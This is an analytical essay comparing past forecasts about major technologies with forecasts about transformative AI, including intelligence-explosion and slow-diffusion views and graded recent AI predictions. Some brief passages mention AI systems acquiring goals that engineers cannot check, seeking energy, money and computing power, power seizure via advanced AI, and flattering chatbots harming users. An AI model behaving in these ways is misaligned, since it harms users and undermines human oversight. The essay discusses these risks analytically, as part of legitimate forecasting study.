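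The apparent accuracy of the decentralisation predictions therefore depends on when they are judged. In 1923 the architect Frank Lloyd Wright announced that the big city "is no longer modern" (quoted in Fishman's *Metropolis Unbound*, 1990). His contemporaries ignored this, but Fishman thinks that the next half-century proved him right. The debate was still going in 2017, when an essay from the Zell/Lurie Real Estate Center disputed the historian Peter Hall's vision of a coming golden age of great cities and predicted that much urban growth would take place in suburbs, towns and smaller cities.

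Forecasts about "the city" also grouped together homes, factories and offices, which respond to different pressures. Cabinet's *Centripetal City* argues that telecommunications "disperses individuals" but "concentrates structures". The dense nineteenth-century downtown could develop only once commuter railways and telephones let homes and factories move out of it. In the mid-1990s the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, said information technology was making metropolitan areas larger and less densely populated, and that some older centres were likely to lose jobs. The office towers still rising in Manhattan are compatible with that account, but not with Gilder's forecast that big cities would become useless.

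### Predictions that break the pattern

The spread of nuclear weapons is the most serious counterexample. Dozens of countries feared attack, yet most of those that could build a bomb did not. One defence of the hypothesis is that alliances created a second pressure, against building one. This defence is fair only if forecasters could have named that pressure beforehand, because a hypothesis that can add a new pressure after every failure can never be shown to be wrong. Forecasters could have named this one, because the main alliances already existed.

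Metcalfe's forecast that the internet would collapse and the forecast that cars would relieve congestion failed for another reason. Each forecaster correctly identified a pressure but didn't account for how people would respond to it.

Pinchot's warning about a private power monopoly and Branscomb's about commerce on the internet were right because both forecasters looked at who stood to gain. Their predictions held even though each technology allowed opposite outcomes and existing interests did much to decide between them.

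The second half of the hypothesis therefore needs changing. Outcomes that depend on existing interests can sometimes be predicted, but the forecaster has to study owners, customers and lawmakers as closely as the technology, which most people who wrote about electricity and cities did not do.

### Competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that one pressure sometimes dominates because military and economic competition narrows a society's choices. A state or company that refuses a more effective technology risks losing to one that adopts it, so the survivors come to resemble one another, whatever their members would have preferred. People have more freedom where competition is weak, and this freedom is easier to see in the details of a few years than in the broad course of a century.

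Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted guns from the seventeenth century, when no foreign power seriously threatened the country. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rushed to acquire modern weapons.

Dafoe's account fits the nuclear arms race well. It also helps to explain why forecasters were wrong about moral improvement, since kindness does not necessarily help in competition. It is less useful for private life, because courtship customs do not decide whether a country wins a war. Nor does it explain the suburbs very well, since families wanted gardens for their own enjoyment and faced no threat of conquest if they went without.

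The "one strong pressure" can therefore be either competition, which puts those who refuse to change at a disadvantage, or a shared limit, such as the length of a day, which restricts everyone even if nobody is competing. Forecasters could rely on either, but they needed to know which one they were using.

### Uncertain uses

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave reasons to expect much less foresight. He argued that people often cannot tell what an invention is for even after it works. For example, patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications.

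The lawyers would also have needed to foresee glass fibres good enough to carry a laser's light over long distances, because a laser was of little use to a telephone company without them. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first one made of optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

New inventions also tend to start out crude. The head of IBM saw little market for computers in the late 1940s, when a leading machine filled a huge room and had 18,000 vacuum tubes. Rosenberg thinks the IBM head judged those machines fairly well but failed to foresee how far they would improve. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences rejected the gas turbine for aircraft because it expected the engine to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year British engineers were running one that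 weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

People also tend to picture an invention as a supplement to whatever it will replace. In the 1830s many expected railways to serve mainly as feeders for canals, and Marconi thought of radio as a way to communicate with ships, which wires could not reach. Even when an invention has a clear use, a market for it may take a long time to develop. Inventors demonstrated facsimile transmission before the telephone, as Elton points out, but most offices had no fax machine until the 1980s.

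This helps explain why forecasters found the uses of electricity and computer networks harder to predict than the use of an atomic bomb, which had only one obvious purpose. But Rosenberg deliberately chose important inventions, which leaves out those that people were right to dismiss, and he calls his evidence anecdotal. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives a more balanced picture, in which forecasts are usually too optimistic but some technologies, such as mobile telephones, surprise even their promoters.

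In a reply printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that Rosenberg had left out one source of uncertainty, the resistance of people who stand to lose from an invention. Mokyr also compared technology with evolution. Biologists know that a 300-pound insect would not survive, even though they cannot predict which species will appear next. Similarly, people might be able to work out the limits on technology even if they cannot predict what will happen within them.

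Some of the best forecasts were about what could not be done. Franck's committee could not know which country would be second to build an atomic bomb, but it knew that secrecy would not stop others from building one. Such forecasts are also risky. The turbine committee went wrong because it treated the weight of the turbines it could imagine as a physical limit.

### Social choice, and two disputed cases

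Many historians of technology think that society shapes machines at least as much as machines shape society. Thomas Hughes argued this in *Networks of Power* (1983), which compares electricity supply in several cities and is summarised in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*. Chicago and Berlin had a few large power stations, while London had a great many small ones. The cities used the same technology, but London's local governments had different powers and guarded them. Once a city had built its system, the engineers, factories and investors that depended on it made it hard to change. Hughes called this technological momentum.

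Hughes treats London as evidence that politics determined the form of the technology. Someone who follows Dafoe would point out that Hughes also found that the lack of a large-scale system held back London's industry. Parliament set up a national grid in 1926, and large stations gradually replaced the small ones. Rosenberg's argument implies that large stations had less of an advantage in 1890 than in 1930, because better generators do little to lower the price of electricity until transmission improves too.

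These explanations are compatible if they apply to different periods. Predicting in 1900 how London would get its electricity in 1910 required an understanding of its local councils, but the cost advantage of large stations was a better guide to 1950. Structural forecasts can therefore be more accurate over longer periods, if competition or cost has time to overcome local arrangements. The movement of factories out of American cities is another example, though nobody in 1925 could have known that it would take until the 1950s.

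Casson's prediction about the American telephone monopoly is harder to judge. He argued that rival companies could not last because customers would have to pay for two telephones. Customers had to do so only while the companies refused to connect one another's calls, so the pressure on rivals depended partly on the law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires*, Fischer explains that the Bell company first used "universal service" to discourage people from using independent companies. By 1913, under political pressure, the phrase had come to mean that competing systems had to interconnect.

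Bell's share of American telephones had fallen to about half by 1910, but it recovered to 80 or 90 per cent in the following years. The monopoly returned even after the government had weakened one of its causes, which could be evidence that economic pressure produced it. But Congress also made it easier for Bell to buy its rivals in 1921, and we can't know whether the monopoly would have returned without that law. Casson therefore gets full credit for predicting the outcome but only partial credit for his reason.

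### Could anyone have picked out the good forecasts?

Correct forecasts are of little use if nobody can tell them from wrong ones at the time. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, point out that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known. A reader could still look for signs that a forecast is more likely to be right.

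Checking whether a forecast stated a mechanism would not have separated Wells's correct forecast from Mumford's incorrect one. Wells explained how travel time would spread out homes, and Mumford explained just as clearly how individual motors would break up the big factory. Checking for a mechanism is more useful for setting aside forecasts that nobody can examine. In 1862 Henry Adams wrote that the human race might some day "commit suicide by blowing up the world", as The New York Review of Books quotes him. The remark looks strikingly prescient now, but Adams gave a reader in 1862 no way to distinguish it from any other gloomy remark.

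Distrusting forecasts that match the forecaster's hopes works better, but not reliably. A reader who followed this rule would have been right to trust Orwell, who forecast a cold war that he plainly dreaded, over the social scientist Joseph Hart, who expected electricity to scatter the cities so that people could "feel the thrill of control and freedom once again" (quoted in Invention & Technology). But Wright also welcomed the end of the big city, and Snow was wrong about a nuclear disaster that he dreaded. Fear can distort a forecast as much as hope, especially when the forecaster wants to frighten people into acting.

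A reader who trusted forecasts based on costs would have preferred Schurr and Marschak to Strauss on atomic power, but would not have caught Metcalfe's mistake, because he also reasoned about costs.

The most promising sign of an accurate prediction is that the forecaster considered opposing forces and asked how people would respond. Wells did this for the suburbs and Brodie did it for nuclear retaliation, while those who expected cars to clear the streets did not. But this sign is easy to find once we know which predictions failed. It can also mislead, since Westinghouse carefully weighed speed against stopping distance and was still wrong about fast electric trains.

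An imperfect sign that a forecast will come true can still be useful. Suppose 40 out of 100 forecasts will come true, and the sign is present in 30 of those 40 and in 30 of the 60 that will fail. Someone who reads only the 60 forecasts with the sign raises the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent, but still can't tell which of them will come true.

A steady fall in costs, which Albright credited for the success of computing forecasts, may be a stronger sign that a forecast will hold, and people can see it at the time. But those forecasts were about devices, so falling costs are much less useful for predicting changes in politics or family life.

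Pool's own forecasts show how hard it is to apply these lessons. He knew the old predictions about the telephone better than almost anyone. Yet Etheredge reports that Pool, in one of his last writings, expected new communications to start changing "unnatural institutions", including the nation-state, large bureaucracies and megacities. By the United Nations' count, the number of cities with more than ten million people rose from 10 in 1990 to 33 in 2018. Pool had hoped for the change he predicted, and he gave too little weight to the reasons people move to big cities.

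Pool was wiser about how confident to be. He said that if three outcomes had probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, he would predict the third and also predict that he would be wrong. A reader who treats forecasts this way can prepare for all three outcomes without having to identify the correct forecaster.

### The verdict on the horizon claims

Some effects of these five technologies could be foreseen, contrary to the strong horizon claim that nobody can know anything about what follows a great change. Bell, Wells and Franck's committee correctly predicted the direction of change and identified causes that later produced much of it. Some kinds of forecast were also more accurate than others, both in the five cases and in the large counts of forecasts, which is further evidence against the claim.

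The weak claim that people can know much less than usual fits the record well. Forecasters predicted direct effects fairly well, structural effects unevenly, and most political and moral effects poorly. They predicted the direction of change better than its timing. Wells's confidence that a careful person can foresee the outline of the future was justified for where people would live, but not for how they would be governed.

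Forecasts were less useful in practice than the grades suggest, because good ones were hard to recognise at the time. In 1925 a reader could have found Wells's account of the suburbs and Pinchot's account of the countryside in the same library. Both men reasoned from physics and costs, and both welcomed what they foresaw. The best reason to prefer Wells was that he had spent several pages on why people might stay where they were.

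## What the record can and cannot say about transformative AI

Anyone who uses the record of earlier technologies to reason about AI has to assume that AI will affect society in broadly the same way. Written out, the argument is:

1. Forecasters of the telephone, electricity, the car, nuclear weapons and the internet predicted direct effects fairly well, and political and moral effects poorly.
2. They succeeded and failed for general reasons, such as rivalry between states, the length of a day and the way people respond when something gets cheaper.
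3. Transformative AI belongs with the earlier technologies, so the same reasons will apply to it.
4. Forecasts about transformative AI will therefore succeed and fail in roughly the same pattern.

The claim that AI belongs with the earlier technologies is the weakest step, because evidence about those technologies cannot establish it. Forecasts of direct effects were clearly better than forecasts of politics for the telephone, electricity and the internet. The nuclear case was mixed, and the car had too few political forecasts to grade. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will hold next time by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. If AI does belong with the earlier technologies, counting only the three clear cases gives a rough estimate of 4/5, or 80 per cent, that the pattern will hold for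 AI.

The rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that this is true of AI, and would give the pattern a 50 per cent chance of holding if it isn't. They should expect the pattern to hold with a probability of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50, or 65 per cent, so history still helps them, but not much.

### The case for slow change

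In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI among the earlier technologies. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that institutions will do much to shape its effects. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

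Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies build with it and from people's decisions to use them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory might train a model to read X-rays in a few months, but a company then has to make it work with hospital software, and a hospital has to decide who is liable for its mistakes. They therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

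*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models largely drafted the review, and its named authors checked it. Its best precedent is electrification, for which it puts the gap between factories' first use of electricity and industry-wide gains at two to four decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn against assuming the same gap for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly; ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

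The cause of the delay in electrifying factories matters more for AI than its length. Paul David attributed the delay largely to mill owners not wanting to scrap working buildings. A law firm can adopt AI without replacing its offices, so this obstacle should be smaller. But manufacturers also had to learn how to organise work around motors, and a law firm whose junior lawyers no longer draft contracts has to find another way to train senior ones. If learning is the main obstacle, AI will spread slowly through established workplaces, and new firms will overtake many of them.

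Software companies provide an early test. Narayanan observes that many of them now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had expected to make engineers obsolete. The companies still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. People who use AI may also misjudge how much it helps. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on users' impressions.

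The atomic bomb is an exception to the pattern of slow adoption. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, because one government paid for the work and no customers had to reorganise their lives around the product. An army might adopt AI that quickly while hospitals take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most definite prediction is also about timing, which earlier forecasters got wrong more often than the direction of change. But most forecasts of when people would adopt cars and online services were too early, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly.

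In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects, because the effects depend on complicated interactions between the technology and people. They think nobody can predict the effects three to five years ahead, even if the models stop improving. When they consider the world beyond the advanced AI they describe, they compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Like Vinge, they think there is a limit to how far ahead people can foresee, but they place it further away than he did.

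Their central thesis amounts to the claim that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which is why they call it "a very weak claim". Like Vinge's claim after he softened it in 1998, it rules out very little. The prediction that change will take decades is more testable, because faster change would contradict it.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break in continuity, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative but still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. Much of their disagreement with people who expect rapid change is therefore about whether self-improving AI would remove that limit.

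### The case for a century in a decade

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view that superintelligence would change daily life very soon after it arrived, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

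They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Each year, AI companies get about ten times as much work from a given amount of computing power and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run their models, so the total work AI can do grows about 25-fold.

Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much useful research as people do. At these rates, it would do about a quarter as much as people a year later, and nearly six times as much as people the year after that. A society could go within two years from barely noticing AI's contribution to depending on it.

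More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, and to do less for fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He fears that AI will make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

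To illustrate the pace they expect, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Since people would not think any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

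MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster change than most people do, but they think many of the resulting problems are foreseeable, including new weapons of mass destruction, the seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable AI, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space. They recommend starting now by spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, designing institutions for the new questions, and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. They don't think people can leave all of this to future AI, because some problems will arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to solve them.

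The historical record gives this list some support, because it is easier to foresee that a problem will arise than how people will deal with it. Franck's committee correctly predicted that governments would struggle to control the bomb, while Kennedy greatly overestimated how many would build one. But forecasters also tended to miss harms that depended on millions of users, such as smog, so a list drawn up in 2025 probably leaves out something important. Better decision-making tools would be useful whatever the list leaves out, while a detailed law on asteroid mining would help only if people start mining asteroids.

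If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of change, forecasts will also go out of date sooner. Puskas's telephone newspaper had about thirty years before radio began to replace it. At ten times the speed, it would have had about three years. Pregnancies would last as long as before, so forecasts about population might hold up longer than forecasts about machines.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

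Vinge expected the future to be opaque because the most important decisions would come from minds more intelligent than the forecaster's, not because of slow adoption or fast research. In *Event Horizon Thesis*, the forum contributor steven0461 (2012) states the argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be superintelligent too, which no human is.

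Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did. They had to give up predicting its moves to build a machine that played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, uses this distinction to answer the claim of total unpredictability. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict either player's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns, but can be fairly sure of arriving.

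Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Deep Blue will take a knight, a 30 per cent chance that it will move a bishop, and a 10 per cent chance that it will do something else. RandomBlue chooses its move at random, using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win far more often.

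The spectator should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on who makes it. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something better than the spectator saw, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing that an agent is intelligent and wants to win therefore adds information that no list of probable moves contains.

Yudkowsky's reply works only if the forecaster knows the agent's goal and has reason to think the agent can achieve it. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't use the driver's skill to predict the destination. The rules of chess define winning, but nobody can write down the goals of a modern AI system that exactly. Engineers train it on examples and feedback, and can't yet reliably check what goals it has acquired.

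Knowing someone's goal is not enough to predict the side effects of pursuing it. A passenger on the way to the airport can predict arriving there, but not which streets the car will help congest. Many of the social effects in the five earlier cases were side effects, such as the smog from cars, which could not have been predicted just by knowing exactly what drivers wanted.

Forecasting is harder still when several capable agents want incompatible things. If Kasparov plays someone equally good, a spectator who knows that both want to win can't predict who will. If rival companies and governments each had powerful AI, forecasting the outcome would be more like predicting that game than predicting the drive to the airport.

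A forecaster can sometimes predict an agent's methods without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, engineers who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, an AI system with almost any ambitious goal would probably find energy, money and computing power useful. This is a structural prediction about machines, and it depends on the system pursuing some goal consistently.

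None of the five earlier technologies made decisions or did research. Brodie could forecast how governments would respond to the bomb because he understood what they feared. That kind of reasoning will still work while people make the important decisions, but it will become less reliable as they hand more of those decisions to AI. Forecasts based on competition may remain more reliable, because a competitor that falls too far behind loses regardless of its goals.

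AI may also make people better at forecasting, an advantage that nobody writing about the car or the telephone had. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Wells fell back on conditional forecasts in 1902. Governments need this kind of forecast most, because they have to compare the results of different policies.

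### What each side assumes about history

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI largely because they hold different beliefs about history, not because they know different things about computers. They call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period to consider when making predictions, and what course technology takes.

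Whether progress seems to level off or accelerate can depend on the period chosen. A single technology usually starts slowly, grows quickly and levels off, as electric drive did. Kurzweil accepts this but argues that each new technology builds on earlier ones and grows more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The five cases cannot settle whether he is right, because they show how society responded to particular inventions, not how quickly the next one will come.

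Transformationalists who call the change inevitable assume that nothing will stop it, and showing this is much harder than showing that the change is likely. Sceptics who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity assume that electricity is a fair comparison, which they also have to show.

Fisher and Severini also point out that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. If enough governments and companies believe that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, they will spend more on AI and the transformation will come sooner. Vail's forecast of a national telephone system was also partly self-fulfilling, although he directly controlled much of the work.

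Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable AI system exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes work, security or politics. They find that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power mostly forecast when an ability will first appear, and that fewer methods address use or social change. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

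In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116. The framing of the questions probably explains part of the 69-year gap, but some researchers may also have expected employers to be slow to use what machines could do.

Studies of old forecasts, like today's AI forecasts, cover what a technology can do more thoroughly than how it changes society. People who consult AI forecasts therefore find little information about social change, which is harder to predict than abilities.

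### Forecasts that can already be graded

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

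The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

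Forecasts about use and social effects had more varied results:

| Forecast | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Todd in 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Most of an expert panel: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Right within a factor of two |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Right on size so far, but too slow |
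| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Many companies reached about that level by late 2026 | Right direction, wrong date |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output | Some programmers used agents, but few companies' output changed much | Mostly wrong |
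| Many commentators: AI fakes manipulate the elections of 2024 | Little sign of it | Wrong |
| Todd and most other forecasters in 2025: no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None | Right, but easy |

The forecasts about tests of ability missed by more than those about use, but this is weak evidence against the historical pattern. The ability forecasts still predicted the right direction, and the forecast of no large economic effects was easy to get right because big changes in GDP are rare.

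It is better to compare one person's predictions about technology with the same person's predictions about society. In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society did not even get the direction right overall. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. This is only one essay, but Arb found the same kind of gap in the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

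Kokotajlo later helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They were grading their own work, but Todd's comparison of revenue suggests that they did not overestimate everything. The scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

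AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a gloomier picture, with one success among five settled forecasts. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its success rate can't be used to judge forecasters in general. One of the failed forecasts came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI became good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

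Forecasters also missed effects that now seem important. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health. People had ended up using two earlier systems, Viewtron and the ARPANET, largely for messages, so someone who knew this might have guessed that many would use chatbots for company.

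### Early evidence on jobs

The evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated that employment had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that this group's employment was 19 per cent below that of its peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. The overall unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards.

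These findings are compatible. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 1 per cent of the workforce. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and a small change in interest rates could hide that. The national unemployment rate is good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but harm to a small group might not show up in it.

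The gap among young workers is also hard to interpret. AI may have caused it, but firms in exposed industries might have cut back on junior staff for other reasons. A gap in 2026 doesn't show whether the effect will spread to older workers or fade as firms create new kinds of junior job. A forecaster in 1900 would have had similar trouble looking at the few factories with electric motors and guessing how the motors would change manufacturing by 1930.

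### How much confidence to have in two predictions

One structural prediction is that competition will push companies and governments to deploy powerful AI sooner than they would without rivals. Signs of this pressure are easy to find. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies may be investing heavily without being sure that transformative AI is near, because it would be catastrophic for them if a rival got there first.

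In the rough test of the one-pressure hypothesis, four of the six predictions with a dominant pressure held, or 67 per cent. The nuclear case suggests when to be more or less confident than that. Scientists were right that the Soviet Union would race to match the American bomb, but officials were wrong that countries such as Canada and Sweden would follow. The leading AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, which were already rivals. The record therefore supports fairly high confidence, perhaps 80 per cent, that competition will keep them deploying more capable systems over the next few years, but much less confidence that every country able to build such systems will do so.

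An agreement that let rivals check on one another would be a good reason to lower the estimate, just as alliances should have led forecasters to lower their estimates of nuclear proliferation.

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The word "could" makes this claim almost impossible to refute. A firmer prediction would be that American unemployment will reach 10 per cent by May 2030 because of AI.

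The three science-fiction writers Arb assessed got about 35 per cent of their gradable forecasts about economic and cultural effects right. A forecast with a definite size and date should do worse. If the direction, size and date each had an even chance of being right, and were independent, all three would be right one time in eight. Earlier promises that machines would end most work, such as Macnie's three-hour day, failed. On the historical record alone, about 10 per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a forecast this specific is right, though nobody could show that it is better than 5 or 20.

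People who lost work to earlier machines could eventually do something that the machines could not. AI might learn the new jobs as well, and then the main reason earlier forecasts failed would no longer apply. A forecaster with good evidence that this was happening should go far above 10 per cent. Some of that evidence could come from tracking whether the young workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied move into other kinds of work, as displaced workers did before, or find that AI is taking those jobs too.
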